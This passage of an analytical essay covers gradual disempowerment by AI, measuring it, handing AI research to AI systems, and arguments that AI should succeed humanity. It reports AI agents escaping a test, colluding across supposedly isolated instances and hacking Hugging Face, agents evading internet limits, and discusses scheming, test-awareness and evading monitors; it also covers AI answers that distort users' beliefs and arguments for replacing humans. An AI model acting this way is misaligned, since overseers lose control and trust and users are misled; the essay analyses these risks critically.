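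Defenders of the paper reply that a warning doesn't make people act on it. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades but have responded slowly. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argued that competition would push people to hand over more even if each person's own AI system served them perfectly.

Defenders illustrate this with two rival teams. The first tells its AI system to make the team as powerful as possible. The second adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. Defenders expect the first team to win, although its people no longer run it. How quickly it wins depends on how much the condition slows the second team's growth. Suppose two companies start out the same size and the first grows by 10% a year. If keeping people in charge cuts the second company's growth to 9%, it will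 still make up 45% of their combined size after 20 years. If its growth falls to 5%, it will make up 28%. The reply therefore works only if the condition slows growth a lot and the government can't impose it on both companies. The second assumption is easier to believe when the rivals are countries.

People may also prefer an adviser that doesn't warn them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make her moral judgements for her, or take over personal decisions that depended on her values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train AI systems to win approval, the systems that warn people least could be the most popular. This is a bigger problem for ordinary users than for presidents, who can pay for a blunt adviser.

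### Owners, voters and the law

AI systems that own nothing and earn no wages can't take people's income, because their profits go to their owners, who are people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that even if AI systems did earn wages, people could tax those wages at more than 50%. People with money would also decide which films and news to pay for, so they would keep their influence over culture. On this view, AI could concentrate power among a few people but would not take it from everyone.

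Defenders answer that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Somebody who loses her savings will get by if she can still work, but may have nothing left if nobody wants her work. Owners would therefore rely more on the state's protection at a time when the state had less need of them. Defenders also point out that what people want to watch depends partly on what they have already watched, so AI systems that produce most culture would influence the demand for it.

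People can also keep legal authority after losing the power that came with it. British tax officials work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. Defenders use this example to suggest that people could one day own the economy in name only. However, English kings noticed that they were losing power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If today's owners resisted as hard, their loss of power would be neither gradual nor quiet.

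*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the ownership objection but accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much, and that states might stop caring about the rest. People who own no shares would have little influence whether a few hundred billionaires controlled the AI systems or nobody did. Whether owners would keep control matters more for choosing remedies, because spreading ownership widely would help only if they did.

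One proposed remedy could make the problem worse. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process.) The tax would pay for public services, but it would also make the state depend on AI revenue, and that dependence is what weakened the workers in the example above.

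A government could reduce this danger by paying the money directly to citizens, as Alaska does with part of the income from its oil fund. Such payments also depend on politics. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. But Alaskans still receive it every year, and candidates campaign on how large it should be.

### Whether people would resist

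Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out most of the ways societies push back. For example, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and US screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. People who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to restore it, a response psychologists call reactance. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because Europe's labour protections and China's one-party rule would lead each to handle AI differently from the United States. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

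He thinks resistance could begin before AI can replace people. If enough people expect to be replaced, they may organise and change both the law and how companies develop the technology. He calls such a break a "social singularity". The public backlash that worried AI executives in November 2026 could be an early sign of this, though it has not stopped anyone from building AI.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues don't, since they call for research and policies to prevent it. Their answer to the historical examples is that strikes work because employers need the strikers. According to Jedlička, they also assume that an AI-equipped security force would hold off a revolution. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect even though employers still needed most workers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed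 early, while people can still withhold work that employers need.

If countries diverge, one that keeps people in charge could show others that it is possible, but it could also fall behind a rival that doesn't. Jedlička accepts that some paths might still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. His argument gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the people who resist would win.

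### Attempts to measure the process

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until it appears, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. That would be reasonable if people could tell how far the process had gone. In RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) report that there is no widely accepted way to track it. They also note that, according to several theories, people might lose the skills, institutions or political standing to reverse the process once it passes a certain threshold.

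Some proposed measures of influence are based on coalitions, meaning groups of people who can decide something together. Counting coalitions can reveal a loss of influence that counting votes would miss. In a council of nine that decides by majority, 256 groups of members are large enough to pass a motion. If the council lets an AI system's proposals stand unless seven members object, every member still has a vote, but only 46 groups are large enough to overturn a proposal.

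Other researchers propose counting what AI does. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that organisations which adopt AI without firm limits will let it start a growing share of their actions, while people intervene less and less. A software company could record how many updates AI tools start and how often staff override them. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators for the economy, culture and other parts of society.

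A falling override rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't show whether staff have stopped paying attention. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that high adoption is similarly ambiguous, since a company whose programmers use AI for all their code may have given them more power to build what they want. It suggests interviewing the people who use AI as well as counting how much they use it.

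Sharma and colleagues made the largest measurement so far, using software to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations without reading them. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes only from conversations on which users had sent feedback, and the mix of users sending it may have changed.

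The study provides little evidence about whether people are losing influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe that process as more permanent and structural than anything a single conversation can show. A voter could be well informed and act on her own values in a state that ignored her, and a man who lets Claude write all his love letters may live in a healthy democracy.

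The first evidence against the argument could come from small cases. If tax offices and companies regularly took work back from AI systems within months and at modest cost, what Hendrycks and colleagues call "irreversible entanglement" would look much less likely. If firms that kept people in charge held their market share for a decade, competitive pressure would look too weak to support the argument.

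The best test of the argument's third step would be a country where AI firms paid most of the taxes. If voters there could still remove a government, and officials and police then enforced a law the AI firms had opposed, that step would be wrong for that country. Similar events today are much weaker evidence, because governments still need human workers.

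## Handing AI research and strategy to AI systems

AI companies may be the first institutions to stop needing people. Their engineers already give existing models much of the work of building new ones. If AI systems took over the rest, they would also decide how to make their successors safe, how fast to proceed and how to deal with rivals.

### How much of the research AI already does

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic reports that Claude now writes nearly all of the company's code, but writing code is only part of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate.

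OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. That direction matters because OpenAI's agents still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when they work alone. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

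Anthropic also has a financial reason to automate research. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan in the company's stock-market filing is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that models built by AI could inherit flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". The company also warns that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

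### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November, METR released a report called *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, its staff had studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

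METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi quotes METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

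The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration never happened. Chan and Huamani also point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the index covers tasks that software can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

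METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. People still ran the research and used AI mostly as an assistant.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the figure could be roughly right even if projects overall went only about twice as fast. If AI does half the steps in a project 12 times as fast and the other half take as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Automating the remaining steps would then save the most time. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12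 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

| Figure | Who produced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions | Anthropic | Self-reported, and code is only part of research |
| Claude led 26% of research and development | Anthropic | Self-reported, with ratings by its own models |
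| OpenAI has an automated research intern | OpenAI | Self-reported, and the system needs human direction |
| Staff are 12 times as productive | Anthropic's staff | Self-reported in informal polls |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | METR | Independent judgement based on Anthropic's data, most of the best evidence unpublished |

### The case for deferring to AI

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a paper from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss how a company might hand over the rest of the work. They use "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. This is much broader than accepting an AI system's forecast.

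They expect deference to become hard to avoid, partly because of the competitive pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They also think that beyond some level of ability, developers will no longer be able to "control" AI systems, meaning that their safeguards would fail if the systems tried to get around them. Even a company with no rivals would face this danger unless it stopped making its systems more capable.

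Greenblatt and Stastny write that deferring to AI systems in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be much better. They think a rushed handoff is probably the best option for a company that can't get more time, but they say they won't argue for that. A company could also defer only partially, for example by letting AI systems run safety experiments while people keep choosing its strategy.

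They want the first handoff to go to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, and probably no more capable than the best human experts. Weaker systems are easier to check and contain, and less likely to be "schemers", systems that hide their real aims until they can act on them.

Greenblatt and Stastny think the extra speed of a more capable system would rarely matter. Suppose people need six months to prepare a safe handoff, and the AI must then do work that would take people two years. At 20 times human speed, it would finish in about five weeks, and at 500 times, in about a day and a half. The faster system would shorten a project of about seven months by only about one month. But if the work would take people 20 years, the slower system would need a year and the faster one about two weeks, so the argument is weaker if making advanced AI safe is a very large job. Greenblatt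 and Stastny reply that the first system could itself decide whether to hand over to a faster one.

Besides research skill, the AI systems would need to anticipate dangers, make sound strategic decisions with little feedback, and do good work on open-ended questions whose answers nobody can check. They would also have to accept correction from a group of people or a human institution. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that matching the best human experts in judgement and safety research would be a reasonable target, as long as the systems could sustain this through the equivalent of decades of work. People would still decide long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, unlike in proposals to let morally reflective AIs decide them.

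Leading experts disagree sharply about AI safety, so a system that matched one of them might inherit that person's mistakes. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that experiments could settle many of the disputes and that plentiful AI labour could pursue several strategies at once. These approaches work for questions an experiment can answer, but they help less with deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept, a decision that is partly moral and affects people outside the company.

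### The Basin of Good Deference

The first AI systems given this work wouldn't have to be perfect if they made their successors better. Greenblatt and Stastny say that systems are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems they build are more so. Each generation would then be better than the last, much as a ball placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom.

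For illustration, suppose one number could measure alignment, and 10% of a system's important decisions go against what its overseers would want. If each successor cuts that share by a fifth, it falls to about 1% after ten generations, but if each raises it by a fifth, it reaches about 62%. People might find it hard to tell the two cases apart early on, since the share in the second generation would be 8% in one case and 12% in the other.

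Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. They argue by analogy with "corrigibility", the willingness to accept correction. A system that wanted people to be able to correct it would help them preserve that trait. The analogy is weaker for wisdom, because a system can sincerely want wise successors but be too unwise to recognise one.

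Staying in the basin also takes effort, which Greenblatt and Stastny call the "deference-goodness tax" and measure as a percentage of the effort put into making AI more capable. If a company puts 100 units of effort into capability and needs another 25 to keep the new systems safe to defer to, the tax is 25%. They think it could be negligible or exceed 100%, and they expect it to fall eventually.

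Even a modest tax would probably require a large increase in the share of research effort that goes to safety. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A 25% tax would put a fifth of all research effort into safety. The comparison is rough because computing is only one kind of research effort and Anthropic has not handed its research over to AI systems.

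A company could take the extra time needed to manage the risks only if it was far enough ahead of its rivals. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that, after a good start, AI systems with a lead of about a month would have a better than 90% chance of managing them. They put a question mark next to the figure and give no calculation for it. They also expect the systems to gain more time, for example by lobbying for policies and by cooperating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. Dealing with adversaries in these ways would extend the handoff from research to foreign policy, which a private company has no authority to conduct, however trustworthy its AI is.

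Greenblatt and Stastny assume throughout that developers have separately made sure that the first systems are not schemers and don't behave differently when they notice a test. They acknowledge that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. Their essay therefore describes what developers would still have to do after solving that problem, which nobody has done yet.

### Three ways to pass the buck

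An AI safety researcher's earlier proposal, "passing the buck", similarly aimed to make human safety researchers unnecessary. Under this proposal, a company has passed the buck once AI agents do most of its research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. This can happen even while people still press an "approve" button. If agents finished 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, the company would need about 104 people working eight-hour days to spend just five minutes reviewing each one.

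The proposal described three ways to do it, which a company could combine.

| Strategy | What the AI system does | What people must establish first | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | Does all the remaining work of building safe superintelligence | That it will stay trustworthy through the whole job | People get only one chance to choose well |
| Iterated | Builds a more capable successor and hands over to it | That it can judge whether its successor is trustworthy | Small faults grow from one generation to the next |
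| Advisory | Advises people on whether to trust it with either job | That its advice about itself is honest and well informed | A system that wants power can recommend itself |

Greenblatt and Stastny's plan is closest to the iterated strategy, in which even a small chance of failure at each handover adds up. If each handover had an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, there would be a nearly 10% chance that at least one of ten did. The basin is meant to prevent this by making each handover safer than the last.

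Under the advisory strategy, people ask an AI system whether to hand power to it but keep the formal decision. This is circular if they have no other evidence that the system can be trusted. Advice against the handover is more useful than advice for it, since a system that wanted power would have little reason to argue against receiving it. A system that recommends the handover should supply arguments and experiments that people can check without taking its word.

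The proposal would let developers hand over work when AI systems are both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. Human researchers also make mistakes and seek approval, but those at a company tend to notice one another's faults. If thousands of copies of one model replaced them, the copies could share a fault that nobody was left to notice. The proposal acknowledges that developers should test AI systems much more strictly than they test employees.

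It also offers some protection if the systems are not aligned. Agents could monitor one another, and the company could reward any that reported misconduct. A similar arrangement helps unpopular dictators stay in power, since each subordinate is afraid to rebel alone. This protection works only while the agents find it hard to cooperate, and they will probably get better at cooperating.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

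The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, expects leaders to get the timing of both kinds of handoff wrong. It thinks they will hand over trust too early, by letting AI systems guard their own data centres and improve themselves while the danger is still high. It expects them to hand over decisions too late, by requiring human approval long after this does more harm than good. For a time, AI systems might then be able to seize power but be prevented from solving problems they could otherwise solve.

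Competition makes the first half of the forecast plausible. Letting AI run a company's computers saves time immediately, and nobody outside the company sees it. Giving up a formal decision is more visible, and pride and legal liability give executives reasons to delay it. The forecasters are not confident, and they note that a period in which AI systems are highly trusted but have little decision-making power could be sensible if the systems were obedient but had somewhat different aims from people.

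One critic objects that a forecast of when a handoff of trust will happen would be hard to prove wrong, because the handoff may have no particular date. A company could address this by having testers estimate each month whether its most capable models could disable its safeguards if they tried. The date of the testers' first yes would be an uncertain estimate of when the models gained that ability, but it would be specific enough that it could be mistaken.

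Other critics disagree about when a handoff would be too early. One thinks giving up control could be right even if there is a serious chance the systems are scheming, because the alternatives might be worse. For example, two countries close to war might trust AI systems to enforce a treaty that neither trusted the other to keep. Another replies that calling such a gamble reasonable makes it more likely. Both could be right, since leaders who expect to be excused for a desperate handoff have less reason to avoid the emergency that leads to it.

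"Too late" also assumes that better decisions are what matters, which is doubtful where people have a right to govern themselves.

### AI agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. They exploited previously unknown software flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Investigators at METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

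The companies responded by slowing some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and using its most capable models with tools, after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

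These incidents are strong evidence against trusting AI systems now. Agents broke limits that kept them from reaching a goal, and the companies' safeguards did not stop them. The July attack also weakens the case for having agents guard one another, because hundreds of them cooperated when they were not supposed to be in contact.

METR thought the July attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. The incidents don't show that the agents wanted power or had a long-term plan. Attacking a company to learn how a test is scored is less alarming than trying to escape human control, but it is still a problem for automated research. An agent that does this might also falsify a safety result if that would raise its score.

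We also can't tell from these cases how often agents behave this way, since the companies disclosed failures without a full count of the occasions when agents stayed within their limits. We don't know whether later models will be better either. Training against such behaviour could teach agents to respect limits or to avoid getting caught.

A company that withholds a model from release can still use it for its own research. Unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. A rule that applied only to public releases would therefore not cover companies handing AI research to their unreleased models.

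### Evidence that would justify a handoff

Developers could collect several kinds of evidence before they handed over research:

- Supervised work: the system does the job for months under human supervision and outperforms the staff, even when testers try to make it fail.
- Rediscovery: developers leave recent safety research out of the training data, then see whether the system can reach the same results.
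- Sabotage tests: testers have a system try to slip faults into a long project and count how many the monitors catch.
- Tests for concealment: developers look for signs that the system behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

Rediscovery tests have the advantage that people know the right answer. For the same reason, they provide little evidence of how well an AI would answer questions that people can't, which are the ones a handoff would leave to the AI.

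A clean record would also need to be very long. If a system completed 3,000 test tasks without a serious betrayal, its true betrayal rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or ten a day at 10,000 tasks a day. Even this calculation holds only if the system treats tests like real work. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in its filing that models' possible awareness of its tests creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A scheming model would behave well in every test it recognised, so even a million passes wouldn't rule out scheming. Developers would need another kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings.

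The company shouldn't be the only judge of this evidence. An executive who believes the company will lose without self-improving AI has a strong incentive to find the AI trustworthy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence, and METR thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR's estimate in November suggests this speedup had begun.

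Access also affects what the public learns. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement sounded more certain than the private one, though it wasn't false.

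METR saw much more than the public did, but Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

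That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from every outsider. On 4 December, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic to show the committee the unredacted report in confidence (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He had asked once before, and Anthropic had declined. Members of Parliament may lack the expertise to judge the evidence, but they could hire people who have it. Neither METR nor the committee can stop a handoff, so a regulator with the same access and the power to forbid one would be a much stronger check.

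### Taking the work back

People could reverse some handoffs more easily than others. A company that lets AI systems choose its experiments can go back to having its researchers choose them, provided they still know how. But if the systems could defeat any attempt to remove them, people would need the systems' agreement to regain control.

Some people who study handoffs suggest that aligned AI could return decisions to people once it had dealt with an emergency, or if it found that it couldn't make a more capable successor trustworthy. It might also slow AI development, since it would have its own reasons to avoid a badly designed successor and might be better than people at negotiating with rivals. These hopes are reasonable for trustworthy systems, but they offer no protection against untrustworthy ones, which people would most need to remove.

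People would also have to be able to do the work themselves. Researchers who only review an AI system's plans could lose that ability, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would. A company that wanted to keep the option of taking the work back would need some teams to carry out whole projects without AI, even while the AI did better work. It would also need computers that the AI systems didn't run, and would have to practise switching to them before an emergency.

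## The view that AI should succeed humanity

Some writers hold the successor view, that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if people died out. They reject the assumption that people should stay in charge, which a company makes when it keeps teams able to take their work back from AI systems.

Supporters make three claims that are easy to confuse:

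- Succession is inevitable: AI will replace people whatever anybody does.
- Succession is permissible: people who allowed it would do nothing wrong.
- Succession is good: the world would be better for it, so people have a reason to bring it about.

The claims that AI succession is inevitable, good, and permissible could each be true without the others. Everyone's death is inevitable, but that doesn't make it good. It is permissible for a couple to have no children, even if their choice doesn't improve the world. Killing a healthy man to give his organs to five patients might save lives overall, but it would still be murder.

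### From Moravec to effective accelerationism

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued that people inherit both genes and a growing stock of knowledge in libraries and computers, which still needs people to maintain it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, that knowledge could pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. Moravec regretted that so much of each person's mind dies with the body, and imagined moving human minds into machines. If that worked, some of our successors would once have been people, which is less alarming than outright replacement.

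Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. He urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
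2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people whom AI has augmented. Augmented people could be our own descendants, so this claim is weaker than it sounds. The first step of his argument is also weaker than it looks, since countries that agreed on little else still phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They would lose far more by giving up advanced AI, but the example shows that people can stop a technology without a world government.

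Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up technology. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* by Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), starts from a physics theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture useful energy and turn it into entropy. They infer that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and they want people to follow this "will of the universe". The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so its supporters don't mind whether the intelligence in those civilisations is human.

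### Why inevitability would not make succession good

A reader of the e/acc notes replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills her death so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger organisms. Her body may feed them, but that doesn't give him a reason to let her die. Similarly, the fact that a forest fire turns stored energy into waste heat faster than a living forest does doesn't give anyone a reason to start a fire.

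Sutton thinks succession could turn out well or badly, so if it were certain, it would make sense to try to make it go well instead of trying to prevent it. But people could still affect when it happened, and a delay would be valuable. Another century of self-government would matter to everyone who lived in it, just as a treatment that gives a patient 30 more years is worth having even though she will die eventually.

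Sutton also says that change should be voluntary, which would mean that people could refuse it. This fits badly with his fourth step, in which the most intelligent beings gain power whether or not anyone else agrees.

### Shiller's argument that succession would be good

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes the most careful case for the third claim, and he doesn't rely on inevitability. His argument runs roughly as follows:

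1. What matters morally is what minds can experience and do, such as joy, love and insight. Species and materials don't matter in themselves.
2. People will be able to build artificial minds that have all of this without the ageing, cruelty and impossible desires that spoil human lives.
3. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones, and more of them.
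4. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when it costs them comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist.
5. People should therefore let humanity die out and devote its resources to artificial minds.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with artificial offspring for company. He says this would be the "good and decent thing", but he doesn't say that people have a duty to do it.

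Shiller defends the fourth step with the example of global warming. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations, even though our choices affect who is born and the people who suffered would owe their existence to those choices. He argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse future, it is hard to explain why we needn't choose a better one.

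Suppose a region could support either 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 6 out of 10, or 100,000 artificial minds, each with a welfare of 9. The artificial minds would have both higher total welfare (900,000 versus 6,000) and higher average welfare (9 versus 6). But on a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, and minds that are never built are not deprived of anything.

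| What the argument claims | View of value it needs | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Species doesn't matter | Experiences and achievements count equally in any mind | Someone who values human relationships and traditions for their own sake |
| Better lives should take the place of worse ones | A future can be better without being better for anyone in particular | Someone with a person-affecting view |
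| Supporting more minds is a further gain | Total welfare matters | Someone who cares only about the average |
| Dying out would cost people little | People's interests mostly end with their own lives | Someone who wants their family or culture to continue |

People can reject Shiller's conclusion without holding what he calls the extreme view that we owe future generations little. He draws on Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child likely to have the best life. Few people think this principle obliges a couple to use strangers' embryos whenever the resulting child would probably be happier than their own. If parents may prefer a child of their own, humanity may likewise prefer human descendants.

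Shiller also answers the objection that struggle gives life depth. He replies that designers could give artificial minds whatever limitations made their lives best, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right ones. That is a good reply if designers have such precise control, but today's developers don't. They train language models on human writing and can't choose a model's traits one by one, as OpenAI learned when its agents hacked Hugging Face.

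### Is it prejudice to prefer people?

Supporters of succession call the preference for humans "speciesism", comparing it to racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought loyalty to humanity was a reasonable attitude for humans, even though humanity has no special importance in the universe as a whole.

Another reply doesn't depend on loyalty. Rejecting speciesism means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. If an AI system could suffer, we would have to take its suffering seriously, but we wouldn't have to create such systems or die out to make room for them. Someone can think a pig's pain matters as much as a person's without wanting happy pigs to replace people.

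Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. If such systems have interests like ours, he is right. But his argument supports giving AI systems rights, not letting them rule, because freeing slaves doesn't give them authority over everyone else.

Shiller's third step also depends on scarcity. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's energy. If AI systems could live in space, as hoped in the e/acc notes, they could leave the Earth to people and lose almost nothing. Human extinction would then add very little to total welfare, even for someone who cared about nothing else. Shiller allows for keeping a small number of people for the sake of diversity.

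### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

AI successors might have no experiences. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society of technological wonders with nobody to benefit from them and called it a "Disneyland without children". If only welfare matters, replacing people with such machines would destroy everything of value. Only someone who thinks achievements matter even if nobody experiences them could see value in such a society.

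Shiller replies that we believe animals have experiences because their behavior and mental processes are similar to ours, and that we could judge artificial minds the same way. This reasoning is weaker for a language model, which could describe feelings convincingly just because it learned from people who had them.

The e/acc notes claim that intelligent "zombies", which think without feeling, would lose out to conscious rivals. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critique of the movement, calls this a central point of dispute. The notes offer no evidence for the claim, and bacteria, which probably feel nothing, have thrived for billions of years.

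Uncertainty about consciousness also shows how demanding maximising total welfare can be. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the 100,000 artificial minds in the example would feel anything. Replacing the 1,000 people would still raise expected welfare from 6,000 to 9,000, but there would be a 99% chance that nobody left in the region could feel anything. Most people would refuse that bet. People could also study consciousness for a century first and still be able to build artificial minds afterwards.

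### What people alive today can claim

Creating someone better off does not cancel the claims of people who are already alive. A hospital may not replace a patient with a happier one the way it may replace an old scanner with a better one. Shiller respects these claims by ruling out killing, but this makes his plan very hard to complete.

Suppose 99% of 8 billion people chose artificial children, while the other 80 million and their descendants had three children per couple. That group would grow by half each generation and pass 10 billion after 12 generations, or about 300 years. Humanity would die out only if nearly everyone in each generation chose artificial children, or if somebody stopped the rest from having biological ones. Shiller accepts that people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, so his argument supports at most a personal choice to raise artificial children.

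People could also lose something even if nobody died early. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless if we knew that nobody would live after us. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that human-like artificial beings could make our lives more meaningful by continuing after we die. This is a reason to create them even if people don't disappear.

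### What would make a successor worthy

Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Being related to a successor therefore isn't enough reason to hand it power. A superintelligence could have goals that are worthless by any human standard, such as turning planets into computers that calculate ever more digits of pi.

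Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, tries to address this by asking what would make a successor "worthy". He wants it to be conscious and able to keep expanding its own powers. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea that he organised in New York in September 2025. There, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch carrying it, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further.

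A conscious and powerful being could still be cruel, so these two traits aren't enough to make an AI a worthy successor. Supporters can reply that human standards of cruelty are too narrow, but then they need another standard of worthiness. If they keep human standards, they have to test whether the AI meets them before it takes over, because a mistake would be permanent. Faggella's condition is therefore a reason to develop AI slowly. The e/acc notes instead favour speed and competition, which reward the winner whether or not it is worthy.

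The Vox reporter objects that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. That is a good argument against admiring a universe of unfeeling machines, but a weaker one if the machines are conscious, because their lives would be valuable to them too.

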